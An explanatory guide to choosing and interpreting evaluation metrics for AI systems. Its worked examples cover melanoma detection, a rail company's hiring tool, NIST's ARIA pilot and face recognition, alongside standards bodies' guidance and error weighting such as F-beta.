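# Choosing evaluation metrics for AI systems and matching them to their use

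## What an evaluation metric is and who sets the rules for choosing one

An evaluation metric is a rule for turning an AI system's recorded behaviour into a number. In the simplest case, someone runs the system on examples with known answers and calculates the percentage it gets right. Developers use these numbers to compare versions of a system, and buyers and regulators use them to judge whether it is good enough for a job. Most tasks have several possible metrics, and two metrics can rank the same two systems in opposite orders because they weight kinds of mistakes differently.

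### A melanoma detector with "99.8% accuracy"

The British company Skin Analytics makes DERM, software that checks a photograph of a mole or other skin lesion for signs of cancer. The Associated Press reported the claim that DERM is 99.8% accurate "in ruling out cancer" (*AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate*, 2025). Most readers would probably take this to mean that DERM is right about 998 of every 1,000 lesions.

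Even if that were so, it wouldn't show much. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that melanoma is very rare in the general population, so a program that always answers "no melanoma" could get a similar score. In a screening project in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, doctors examined the skin of 360,288 people in 2003 and 2004 and found 585 melanomas, or about one for every 616 people (Waldmann, Nolte and colleagues, 2012, *Skin cancer screening participation and impact on melanoma incidence in Germany*). If the doctors found every melanoma, the always-"no" program would have been right about 99.8% of these people but missed all 585 melanomas.

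The figure for DERM is a different kind of number. It matches one in NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper on using such software in skin cancer clinics. The health service commissioned the paper from the firm Edge Health, and NHS England's *Exploring the future* presents it as an independent report. Edge Health studied 33,693 lesions from ten hospital pathways and found that 99.8% of those DERM labelled as not melanoma were indeed not melanoma. On the same data, only about 82% of all DERM's answers were right, and almost all the errors were false alarms. About 2.5% of the lesions were melanomas, so the always-"no" program would have scored 97.5% on both measures, which is better than DERM on the share of all answers that were right but worse on the share of "not melanoma" answers that were right.

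### The four outcomes and the rates that come from them

A yes-or-no detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Evaluators count how often each happens and put the counts in a grid called a confusion matrix:

| | The lesion is melanoma | The lesion is not melanoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System answers "melanoma" | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| System answers "not melanoma" | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

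Filling in the grid requires knowing the correct answer for each case from a source other than the system. For DERM, the analysts had clinicians' diagnoses and, for some lesions, laboratory results from tissue samples.

The common metrics for this kind of task are ratios of the four counts. Medical writers use different names for several of them, which the table gives in brackets. The last column shows what the always-"no" program would have scored in the German screening project, where it would have had 585 false negatives, 359,703 true negatives, and no true or false positives.

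| Measure | In words | Formula | Always-"no" program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 99.8% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of true melanomas that the system finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of "melanoma" answers that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | Undefined, since it never answers "melanoma" |
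| False positive rate (1 − specificity) | Share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of "not melanoma" answers that are right | TN / (TN + FN) | 99.8% |
| Base rate (prevalence) | Share of all cases that are melanoma | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 0.16% |

The base rate is a fact about the people or lesions under test, and the system has no influence on it. But it has a large effect on accuracy. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. A fraction *b* of the cases are melanomas, and the system gets a fraction *r* of those right. The other 1 − *b* are harmless, and it gets 1 − *f* of those right. So:

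accuracy = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*)

In the German data *b* is 0.0016, so finding every melanoma instead of none raises accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points. Suppose a detector found all 585 melanomas but wrongly flagged one in every hundred healthy people. Its accuracy would be 99.0%, which is worse than the always-"no" program, though almost any patient would prefer it. It would also send about 3,600 healthy people to a dermatologist, for a precision of 14%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many dermatologists there are and on how bad a needless appointment is compared with an untreated cancer. Choosing accuracy as the metric settles that comparison in advance, because it treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally important, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note.

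### From a quality to a number

Several decisions lie between wanting a good melanoma detector and printing "99.8%", and evaluators have separate words for them.

They start from a use case, meaning a task that particular people do in a particular setting, with known consequences of error. For example, NHS England wants software that can pick out harmless lesions among patients with suspected skin cancer, so that dermatologists can spend their time on the other cases. According to NHS England, only about 1 in 10 people referred for suspected skin cancer have urgent skin cancer, so the software could save a lot of time.

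A property is a quality that someone claims a system has, such as accuracy. *SI measurement and evaluation*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also lists reliability, robustness, privacy, safety and several others. These terms are too vague to measure directly, so an evaluator has to settle on a construct, the precisely defined concept that the test is meant to capture.

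The choice of construct can change the results quite a bit. Edge Health counted a melanoma as a false negative whenever DERM failed to label it as melanoma, and found 59 of them. But DERM had marked 19 of those 59 as some other suspicious lesion, so a dermatologist would have looked at them anyway. DERM therefore failed 59 times if the construct is "recognises melanoma", but 40 times if it is "does not send home a patient with melanoma". The analysts knew their definition might be overcautious, but kept it so that they could compare DERM with published studies of dermatologists.

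NIST's draft paper *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) loosely defines a metric as a mathematical function from a system's possible outputs to numbers or categories. Recall and negative predictive value are two examples. Edge Health chose negative predictive value because its main question was whether DERM could safely discharge patients on its own, which depends on how far one can trust DERM's negative results.

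A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. One for melanoma might consist of several thousand photographs with confirmed diagnoses, and every company would test its software on the same photographs. DERM's 99.8% doesn't come from such a benchmark, since the analysts used lesions from actual patients between April 2022 and January 2024.

The word "threshold" causes confusion because it has two unrelated uses. Many detectors compute a score for each case, and the decision threshold is the score above which they give a positive answer. If an engineer lowers it, the detector finds more melanomas and also raises more false alarms. The acceptance threshold applies to the system as a whole, and is the metric value that it must reach before anyone may use it. Edge Health proposed a negative predictive value of 99%, just above the 98.9% that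 it estimated for dermatologists who saw patients in person. (It called this figure a "benchmark", in the everyday sense of a level to aim for.)

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. External validity is how well the result holds in real use. Edge Health's data came from real patients, which helps external validity, but only for similar patients. The most common skin types in the data were 2 and 3 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 for very pale skin to 6 for very dark skin, so the 99.8% is better evidence about fair skin than about dark skin. The negative predictive value also depends on the base rate. If the general public used DERM at home, melanoma would be rarer among them, and the negative predictive value would rise even if the software were no better.

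### Two meanings of "accuracy"

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of correct answers, as in the table above, but European Union law uses the word more broadly. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from "high-risk" AI systems, which are those that can significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think a melanoma detector would probably be one of them. When the European Commission requested technical standards for the Act, it described accuracy as the "capability of the AI system to perform the task" that its designers built it for, and warned against confusing this with "statistical accuracy".

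The always-"no" program has a statistical accuracy of 99.8% in the German screening data but cannot detect melanoma. Conversely, a system with a statistical accuracy of 82% may be good enough in the legal sense if nearly all its errors are false alarms and a dermatologist sees those patients next. The Act therefore leaves the choice of metric to the company that puts the system on the market, which has to list its metrics and justify them in its technical documentation.

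Other writers use "accuracy" even more loosely. NIST's 2021 draft uses "performance accuracy" as a heading for a family of metrics, and the DERM headline used "accuracy" for a negative predictive value. It is therefore worth asking for the formula behind a quoted accuracy figure.

### Who writes the guidance

Official bodies mostly offer advice on how to choose a metric, run a test and document both. None publishes a table of which metric to use for which product. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, neither the AI Act nor existing technical standards prescribe metrics for specific contexts. NIST explained in 2021 that it would not prescribe them because AI has too many applications, settings and properties for any single metric to be meaningful across all of them, and the agency could not take on each application individually.

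NIST has worked in this field the longest. It dates its work to the late 1960s, when it began to measure how well automated systems identified fingerprints. It has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, mainly for accuracy and robustness, in areas such as speech, face recognition and text search. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports on a programme called the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. NIST's guidance is voluntary, as are the standards it helps to write.

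A small centre within NIST works with AI companies on testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the innovation-policy group SSTI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST's web pages now use "SI" instead of "AI". Its tasks include testing models for national security risks, under voluntary agreements with their developers, and helping industry develop voluntary standards (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

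The centre's independence is in doubt. In November 2026 its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press story in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

International standards for AI come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission set up jointly in 2017. One of its documents, ISO/IEC TS 4213, covers how to assess machine learning systems that sort cases into classes, as DERM does. Companies can choose whether to follow these standards, unless a contract or law requires them to.

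The European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It writes standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request, and in January 2026 it was still drafting the one on accuracy and robustness. These standards are also voluntary, but companies have a stronger reason to follow them, because once the EU has formally cited a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

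Finally, governments can compare their approaches to testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which nine countries and the EU formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has no power over companies. Its guide to automated tests of language models, *Best Practice*, is for outside evaluators and draws heavily on a NIST document. The guide tells them to decide why they are testing, and to define the construct, before they pick a benchmark. It also shows how the right metric can differ between two buyers of the same product. An employer who is afraid of overlooking strong job candidates may want software with high recall, while one who mainly wants to filter out unqualified applicants may prefer high precision.

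## Turning a use case into a list of things to measure

An employer can't sensibly choose between recall and precision until it knows how it will use the hiring software and which mistakes would hurt it. In published guidance, the choice of metric therefore comes late. The evaluator first states the decision that the results will inform, then describes the users, the setting and the consequences of each error. The evaluator next lists the constructs to measure, defines each in terms of something observable, and notes what the definition leaves out. After that, the evaluator picks metrics and gives a reason for each.

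### From a decision to a metric

A hypothetical rail company in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) is a good example for working through these steps. The company has 1,000 employees and is considering an outside firm's tool for hiring Rail Operations Controllers, who do safety-critical work. The tool ranks applicants, and human resources (HR) staff can ask a chatbot about them.

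Suppose the company is deciding whether to pilot the tool. It has to compare the tool with its current way of hiring, so it needs to measure both. If it had already decided to buy a tool and was choosing among three vendors, it would mainly need results from the same tests for all three vendors' tools.

The company then describes who will use the tool and under what conditions. The screeners have many applications and little time. They can't see much of how the tool ranks candidates, and they have begun to trust the top-ranked ones by default. If the tool ranks a weak candidate too high, the company wastes an interview or, at worst, hires someone who handles a disruption badly. If it ranks a strong candidate too low, that person loses a chance at a job, and the company probably never finds out, because nobody interviews them. Evaluators therefore can't count these missed candidates from the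 hiring records alone. Someone has to read a sample of the low-ranked applications.

To find the constructs, Holmes and colleagues begin with the questions that people in the company care about and match each to a concept:

| What people want to know | Construct |
| --- | --- |
| Does the tool save my staff time or make extra work? | Productivity |
| Do employees rely on it too much and lose important skills? | Over-reliance |
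| Does it shift liability onto frontline workers? | Accountability |
| Who keeps benefiting, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity |

These names still need definitions. The question about over-reliance has two parts: whether screeners follow the tool when it is wrong, and whether they lose the ability to judge applications without it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to look for such components and measure them separately. The first might be defined as the share of wrong rankings that screeners follow, with a panel of experienced controllers deciding which rankings are wrong without seeing what the screeners did. This measure leaves out the loss of skill, which might take years to show. The company should record that omission, because otherwise people may take a good result as evidence that screeners have kept their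 skills.

The obvious metric is the override rate, which is how often screeners overrule the tool. It is cheap if the software logs it, and Holmes and colleagues list the frequency of overrides among the things the company needs to find out. But it doesn't measure over-reliance as just defined. Suppose the screeners try two tools on 200 applications each:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
| --- | --- | --- |
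| Wrong rankings | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong rankings that screeners overrode | 10 | 10 |
| Right rankings that screeners overrode | 6 | 6 |
| Override rate | 16 / 200 = 8% | 16 / 200 = 8% |
| Share of wrong rankings that screeners followed | 30 / 40 = 75% | 6 / 16 = 38% |

Screeners overrode both tools at the same rate, but they followed 75% of Tool A's wrong rankings and only 38% of Tool B's. A low override rate can mean that the tool is usually right or that nobody is checking. The reason to choose the metric in the last row is that it distinguishes between these two possibilities, but it takes more work because the panel has to reread the applications.

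### Three published procedures

The Network's July 2026 guide covers automated tests of language models, in which software grades the answers. The evaluator has to write down the purpose, an operational definition of the construct, what the definition excludes, and a rationale that connects each task and metric to the definition. The evaluator should also consider whether the test is meant to predict a real-world outcome or measure an abstract concept. The Network acknowledges that once evaluators have decided to automate the grading, they tend to choose constructs that a machine can score easily, even if they care more about something else. They would miss over-reliance, for example, because the guide doesn't cover studies of people using a system.

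Holmes and colleagues call their procedure context specification. Evaluators interview staff, managers and others whom the tool affects, and they read internal documents. A language model can help summarise the documents, but evaluators usually learn about informal workarounds and time pressure only through conversation. They then write a Context Brief that records who is involved, where in the workflow those people make decisions, what constrains them, and what remains uncertain.

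The brief also sets out "linking mechanisms", plausible ways for the software's behaviour to lead to an outcome. In the rail example, screeners under time pressure may accept the ranking without reading further, and the chatbot's summary of a candidate may affect how they read the application. For each open question, the evaluators note whether a computer test could answer it or whether someone has to watch the tool in use. They leave the choice of final metrics for later.

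The third and broadest procedure is NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft for any organisation and any kind of AI system that was open for public comment until October 6. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation builds an assessment to suit its own objectives. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

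| | The Network's guide | Context specification | TEVV-Athlon (draft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended user | Outside evaluators of language models | Organisations deciding whether and how to use an AI tool | Any organisation that assesses AI systems |
| Main things to write down | Purpose, definition of the construct, exclusions, reasons for tasks and metrics | People, workflow, constraints, linking mechanisms, uncertainties, evidence needed | Objectives, concepts to measure, Events, Tools and Blocks |
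| Where it ends | Running and debugging the tests; interpretation is out of scope | Before the choice of final metrics | Interpreting the results for a decision |

The three overlap less than one might expect, and an organisation could combine them. The rail company would probably get the most from context specification at the start, because its biggest worry is how screeners behave. The Network's questions would then help it write exact definitions. The last TEVV-Athlon stage covers what to conclude from the results, which the other two do not.

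There is hardly any evidence that such procedures lead to better decisions. Holmes and colleagues say that their example can't replace observation, and they call for trials in real organisations with limited time, staff and money. No one appears to have published a comparison of decisions made with and without such a procedure. The effect of formal standards is also an open question. In 2026 NIST published a report on how one might assess the impact of developing AI standards.

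The case for the procedures therefore rests on the argument that a badly chosen metric misleads people however carefully they calculate it, and that a written definition makes the bad choice easier to notice. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a busy HR department would produce a good Context Brief or that its managers would act on one. Holmes and colleagues expect difficulties because many organisations have no one who can run the interviews well, and internal documents are often incomplete or out of date.

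Marks, a risk consultant, has seen organisations become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He expects pressure to turn TEVV-Athlon into a checklist too, and would rather have managers ask why the evaluators chose these measurements and what they didn't test.

### Testing the model, the system and the outcome

Over-reliance depends on the screeners as well as the software, so testing the ranking model alone cannot measure it. In a model test, evaluators give the model fixed inputs and grade its outputs. A system test also covers the interface, any filters and the people who use the system. The rail company could use a model test to measure how closely the rankings agree with those of experienced controllers, and a system test to find out whether screeners read the chatbot's summary before they read the application.

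Researchers in language technology make a related distinction between intrinsic evaluation, which grades the output itself, and extrinsic evaluation, which measures whether the output helps with the larger task it is for. For software that transcribes a doctor's dictated notes, the share of words it gets wrong is an intrinsic measure, and the time the doctor saves is an extrinsic one. Model tests are usually intrinsic, but a system test can be too, for instance if members of the public chat with an application and experts then grade its answers.

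*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes capability evaluations from impact evaluations, which typically involve human subjects and treat the AI system's help as an "intervention", much as a medical trial treats a drug. The Network describes one type, the human uplift study, which measures whether people can do a task better with an AI system than with, say, an internet search. Guidance on these studies is still at an early stage. NIST released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on November 24 and is taking comments until February 22.

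Extrinsic results are closer to what a buyer wants to know, but they are harder to get and to interpret. Holmes and colleagues point out that controlled tests are clear and repeatable because they remove the circumstances of real use, whereas field studies keep those circumstances and have more variable results. If hiring got worse after the rail company adopted its tool, the cause might be the model, the chatbot, poorly trained screeners or a bad year for applicants. A test of the model would help to narrow down the cause.

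Holmes and colleagues did their work within the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a group at Virginia State University that aims to make evidence from real users easier to obtain. According to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), FRAME has large remote panels of people carry out tasks with commercial AI systems and describe how they used, repurposed or abandoned the systems. A separate "metrics hub" then turns the results into evidence for decision-makers.

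### What NIST's ARIA pilot found

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme has tried several levels of testing on the same applications. For the pilot, five organisations submitted seven applications built on language models (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). NIST set three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot (TV Spoilers), respecting the user's diet and preferences (Meal Planner), and giving correct travel information (Pathfinder). NIST chose these as harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. For example, spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

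Each application went through three kinds of test. In model testing, NIST used a fixed script. For Meal Planner, NIST asked for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, then changed the request to suit a vegetarian, a budget under $50, someone with nut allergies, and someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, human testers tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for something they might really want, such as planning a meal around their own diet. Annotators then judged all 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

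NIST combined these judgements into scores for how far the output failed to meet the requirements of the intended use. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is worse. NIST (2025) gives three examples:

| | Pathfinder (application A) | TV Spoilers (application B) | Meal Planner (application C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
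| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner did worst on the script and best with ordinary users, while the TV application showed the opposite pattern. Running only the model tests would have given a misleading picture of both. The overall score equals the worst of the three levels in each column, so the meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from the script, which had just eight prompts. One prompt was a request for the food "the more raw, the better", which few people planning a barbecue would make.

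On the field testers' questionnaires, the TV application scored 0 for revealing spoilers, the best possible score, but 5 out of 10 each for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. Perhaps it avoided spoilers partly by not saying much. An automated test that only searched the answers for spoilers would have missed this problem. NIST partly anticipated it, because its rules for the application also counted withholding harmless information as a violation.

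One shouldn't read too much into the exact numbers, because the script for TV Spoilers had only three prompts. The field scores also average the annotators' judgements with the testers' own, whereas the script had no human testers. Going by the annotators alone, the TV application did slightly worse in red teaming (3.75) than in field testing (3.58), but the meal planner still did far worse on the script than in any other test.

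The pilot also had trouble with its constructs. Before NIST calibrated the annotations, annotators couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules in 111 of 741 answers (15%). NIST also matched questions to constructs only after running the tests. It now intends to do this while designing the questions, as the published procedures recommend.

### One technology with three uses

Face recognition shows how much the right metric can depend on the use, even when the software is the same. The software converts each photograph of a face into a string of numbers and calculates a similarity score for two of them. If the score is above the decision threshold, the system treats the two photographs as the same person. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests of this technology, stresses that the system's owner sets the threshold in order to carry out a policy. NIST has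 separate tests, with different error rates, for different uses:

| Use | Error to keep under control | What NIST holds fixed | What NIST compares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity check | Accepting an impostor | False match rate, at 1 in 1,000,000 | Share of genuine pairs that the software rejects |
| Watchlist alert | Flagging people who aren't on the list | False positive identification rate, at 3 in 1,000 | Share of listed people whom the software misses |
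| Investigative search | Leaving the right person out of the results | Threshold, at zero | How often the right person comes first |

An identity check is a one-to-one comparison, such as a traveller's face against the photograph in their passport. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported in March 2026 that NIST had tested more than 350 algorithms at a default false match rate of one in a million. One from Iris ID wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs in a test with border photographs. An airport may well accept those error rates, which mean that about 1,080 of every 100,000 honest travellers would have to see an officer and a random impostor would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting through.

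The same setting works much less well for a watchlist, because the software compares each passer-by with everyone on the list. Write *f* for the false match rate and *N* for the number of people listed. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent passer-by matches at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

With *f* at one in a million and 10,000 people on the list, this comes to about 1%. A station with 100,000 passengers a day would get about 1,000 false alerts a day. In a database of 12 million faces, the size that Grother uses in his demonstrations, each search for someone who isn't there would produce 12 false matches on average. (Real comparisons aren't fully independent, since twins and siblings look alike.)

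For this kind of use, evaluators therefore need an error rate per search instead of per comparison. NIST calls the per-search rate the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that return a match. In its 2024 results, NIST compared how often algorithms missed people who were in the database when this rate was 0.003, according to Biometric Update.

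Even a false alert rate of 0.003 could be too high for a busy station, where it would mean 300 false alerts a day. If ten people on the list walk through and the system catches nine, only 9 of the 309 alerts would be right, a precision of 3%. A station with two guards to follow up alerts would need a higher threshold, even though the system would then miss more of the people on the list.

In an investigative search, a detective has a photograph of an unknown person and wants a list of candidates to examine. NIST sets the threshold to zero, so every search returns candidates whether or not the person is in the database. A false positive rate would be useless here because it would always be 100%. The important things to measure are whether the right person is on the list and how near the top. NIST (2021) therefore defines the miss rate for searches as a function of database size, the threshold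 and the number of candidates that someone examines.

In an example from Grother's slides, eight candidates have scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. A threshold of 3.0 would keep only the first, even though the second scored 2.998. That may be sensible for an automatic decision, but a detective can easily look at both.

Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that the company Keyless put the right person first in 99.93% of such searches, in a database of 1.6 million good-quality mugshots. That figure covers only searches for people who were in the database. If the suspect isn't in it, the software still returns a list, and everyone on the list is the wrong person. It would be a serious mistake for a detective to read 99.93% as the chance that the top candidate is the culprit.

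### Tailored metrics and the loss of comparability

An obvious objection is that no one can compare systems if every organisation designs its own metrics. A vendor could also choose whichever metrics make its product look best and say that they suit the use case. NIST's history gives the objection some weight. In its design document for ARIA, NIST notes that for decades it has run evaluations with common tasks, data and metrics, which lowers the cost and lets others reproduce the results. The example scores from ARIA, by contrast, can't show which of the three applications is best. NIST warns against comparing them because each comes from a different application doing a different task.

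The usual reply is that evaluators can keep a common core of tests and add tailored ones. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, who leads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, said NIST sees the importance of "both generalizable and context-specific evaluation approaches". Face recognition is already evaluated roughly this way. NIST runs every algorithm on the same private collections of photographs and fixes one error rate so that the others can be compared across algorithms. It doesn't certify products or tell airports what threshold to use. An airport can shortlist algorithms from NIST's results, then try them with its own cameras and passengers.

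This helps only if the core stays fairly close to the use. Even within NIST's 2024 search tests, the company NEC came first in half of the categories, and Cloudwalk and SenseTime shared the rest. The winner depended on the type of photograph and the size of the database. People also optimise for a shared test. According to Marks, the TEVV-Athlon draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target, and recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real conditions.

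The rail company could ask every vendor to rank the same set of old applications, then have its own screeners try the two best systems. If the vendor that won the first test did worse in the trial, the company should usually go by the trial, provided it was large enough that the difference was unlikely to be luck.

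## Choosing measures of accuracy

Standards bodies organise accuracy metrics by task, meaning the kind of processing a system does, regardless of who uses it or why. Classifying photographs, drawing a box round every pedestrian in a video and translating a sentence are different tasks. Knowing the task rules out most metrics, since a translation, for example, has no false positive rate. Several metrics usually remain, and choosing between them requires deciding how bad each kind of error is, which the standards don't do.

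### What the standards settle

CEN-CENELEC's *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026), draft European standard prEN 18281, defines about 40 metrics in one clause and assigns them to tasks in the next. CEN sent the draft to members for comment in March 2026, and its catalogue entry lists March 2027 as the publication date.

For classification, the draft refers readers to the ordinary definitions of precision and recall. Object detection uses the same metrics, but the evaluator first needs a rule for when a predicted box matches a real object. The usual rule relies on intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the predicted box for a pedestrian is the right size but sits too far left by 30% of its width. Its intersection over union is 0.7 / 1.3, or 0.54. The box counts as a correct detection at a cut-off of 0.5,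 which CEN-CENELEC describes as typical, but at 0.6 it counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false alarm.

Two laboratories could therefore publish different F1 scores for the same system without either making a mistake. To prevent this, the draft requires every calculation to be reproducible, and for some metrics it lists the settings that evaluators must report, such as the matching threshold in an object-tracking metric. Evaluators must also guard against undefined results, such as the precision of a program that never answers "yes". If some classes are much rarer than others, evaluators must use an established remedy, such as balanced accuracy or an average over classes.

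For classification in general, the main document is ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), or ISO/IEC TS 4213. It has separate metrics for yes-or-no tasks, for tasks with several classes, and for tasks in which one item can have several labels. It also sets conditions for a fair comparison. All the models must face the same test data, none of those data may appear in the training data, and developers may not use the test data to tune a model's settings. They should report the settings, along with any known quirks in how someone collected the training data. If all the cat pictures are sharp and all the dog pictures are blurred, for instance, a model may learn to tell sharp from blurred. The draft that will replace this document, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), adds the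 other three tasks in its title. (Regression means predicting a number, and clustering means grouping similar items without labels.)

ISO/IEC 23282 does the same for language. DIN, the German standards body, published a draft in September as *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* (2026) and took comments until November 4. The draft covers automated metrics, procedures for human judges, and criteria for quality and errors, then goes through dozens of tasks, from identifying a language to writing source code.

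These documents make scores comparable but leave users to weigh the errors. CEN-CENELEC notes that the selection and weighting of metrics also depend on the setting and the potential consequences of error. ISO/IEC likewise notes that the right metric depends on the use case. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that standards for specific tasks will go much further, because European standards bodies typically avoid hard questions of value.

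### Three melanoma detectors

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have melanoma, and can choose among three detectors. Model A always answers "no melanoma". Model B has 90% recall and 90% specificity, meaning it clears 90% of the people who don't have melanoma. Model C has 60% recall and 99% specificity.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanomas found | 0 | 90 | 60 |
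| Melanomas missed | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 0 | 990 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 90% | 98.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 90% | 79.5% |
| Precision | Undefined | 8.3% | 37.7% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Model A has the highest accuracy, Model B the highest balanced accuracy, and Model C the highest F1, so the seller of any of the three could truthfully advertise the best score.

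The clinic can get out of this by asking how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed melanoma. Call that number *w*. The total harm from each model, in units of one false alarm, is:

- Model A: 100*w*
- Model B: 10*w* + 990
- Model C: 40*w* + 99

Model B does less harm than Model C when 10*w* + 990 < 40*w* + 99, which simplifies to 30*w* > 891, or *w* > 29.7. In other words, Model B finds 30 more melanomas than Model C at the price of 891 more false alarms, or 29.7 for each extra melanoma. The same arithmetic gives the other crossing points, including the one at which the clinic should skip the software and send everybody to a dermatologist:

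| One missed melanoma is as bad as | Least harmful choice |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 1.65 false alarms | Model A |
| 1.65 to 29.7 false alarms | Model C |
| 29.7 to 891 false alarms | Model B |
| More than 891 false alarms | Refer everyone |

The clinic only has to decide which row it is in, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact value of *w*. If a false alarm means a short appointment for the patient, many doctors would probably put *w* well above 30. They might not if dermatologists are so scarce that 891 extra appointments would delay other patients' cancer treatment.

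Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise the ethical objection that any such number implies one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, an idea some people reject. But the clinic can't avoid the comparison by using a standard metric, because those have weights built in. Accuracy sets *w* to 1. Balanced accuracy sets it to 99 here, because a missed melanoma lowers recall by one part in 100 and a false alarm lowers specificity by one part in 9,900. In the German screening project, where about one person in 616 had melanoma, balanced accuracy would have set *w* to about 615.

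So the weight in balanced accuracy comes from how rare melanoma is in the test data, not from what happens to the patients. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a review of 32 measures, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object more generally to confusing rarity with the seriousness of errors. How serious an error is depends on the decision that follows, not on how rare the disease is in a population. Following the European draft's rule on rare classes will stop Model A from winning, but the evaluator still needs to check whether the weight built into the replacement measure is sensible.

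### F-beta

A common way to express a preference for recall or precision is the F-beta score, of which F1 is a special case:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Values of β above 1 give more weight to recall than to precision, and values below 1 do the reverse. Many people use F2 when they worry about missed cases. For the melanoma detectors, Model C still has the higher F2, at 0.54 compared with 0.30 for Model B. Model B scores higher only when β exceeds about 4.1.

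It is hard to know what β should be. Rewriting the formula in terms of counts gives:

F_β = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

Setting β² equal to *w* can lead the clinic to choose the wrong model, even though a missed case has β² times the weight of a false alarm in the denominator. Suppose the clinic decides that *w* is 20. The total harm is then 1,190 for Model B and 899 for Model C, so the clinic should choose Model C. But with β² = 20, the F-beta score is higher for Model B (0.61) than for Model C (0.58). The rankings differ because the F-beta formula also includes the true positives. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue more generally that even someone who knows exactly how much to favour recall will find it difficult to translate that into β.

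F-beta also leaves out the true negatives, so the score depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. If "not melanoma" is the positive class, Model A, the useless program, again has the highest F1, at 0.995, compared with 0.993 for Model C and 0.947 for Model B.

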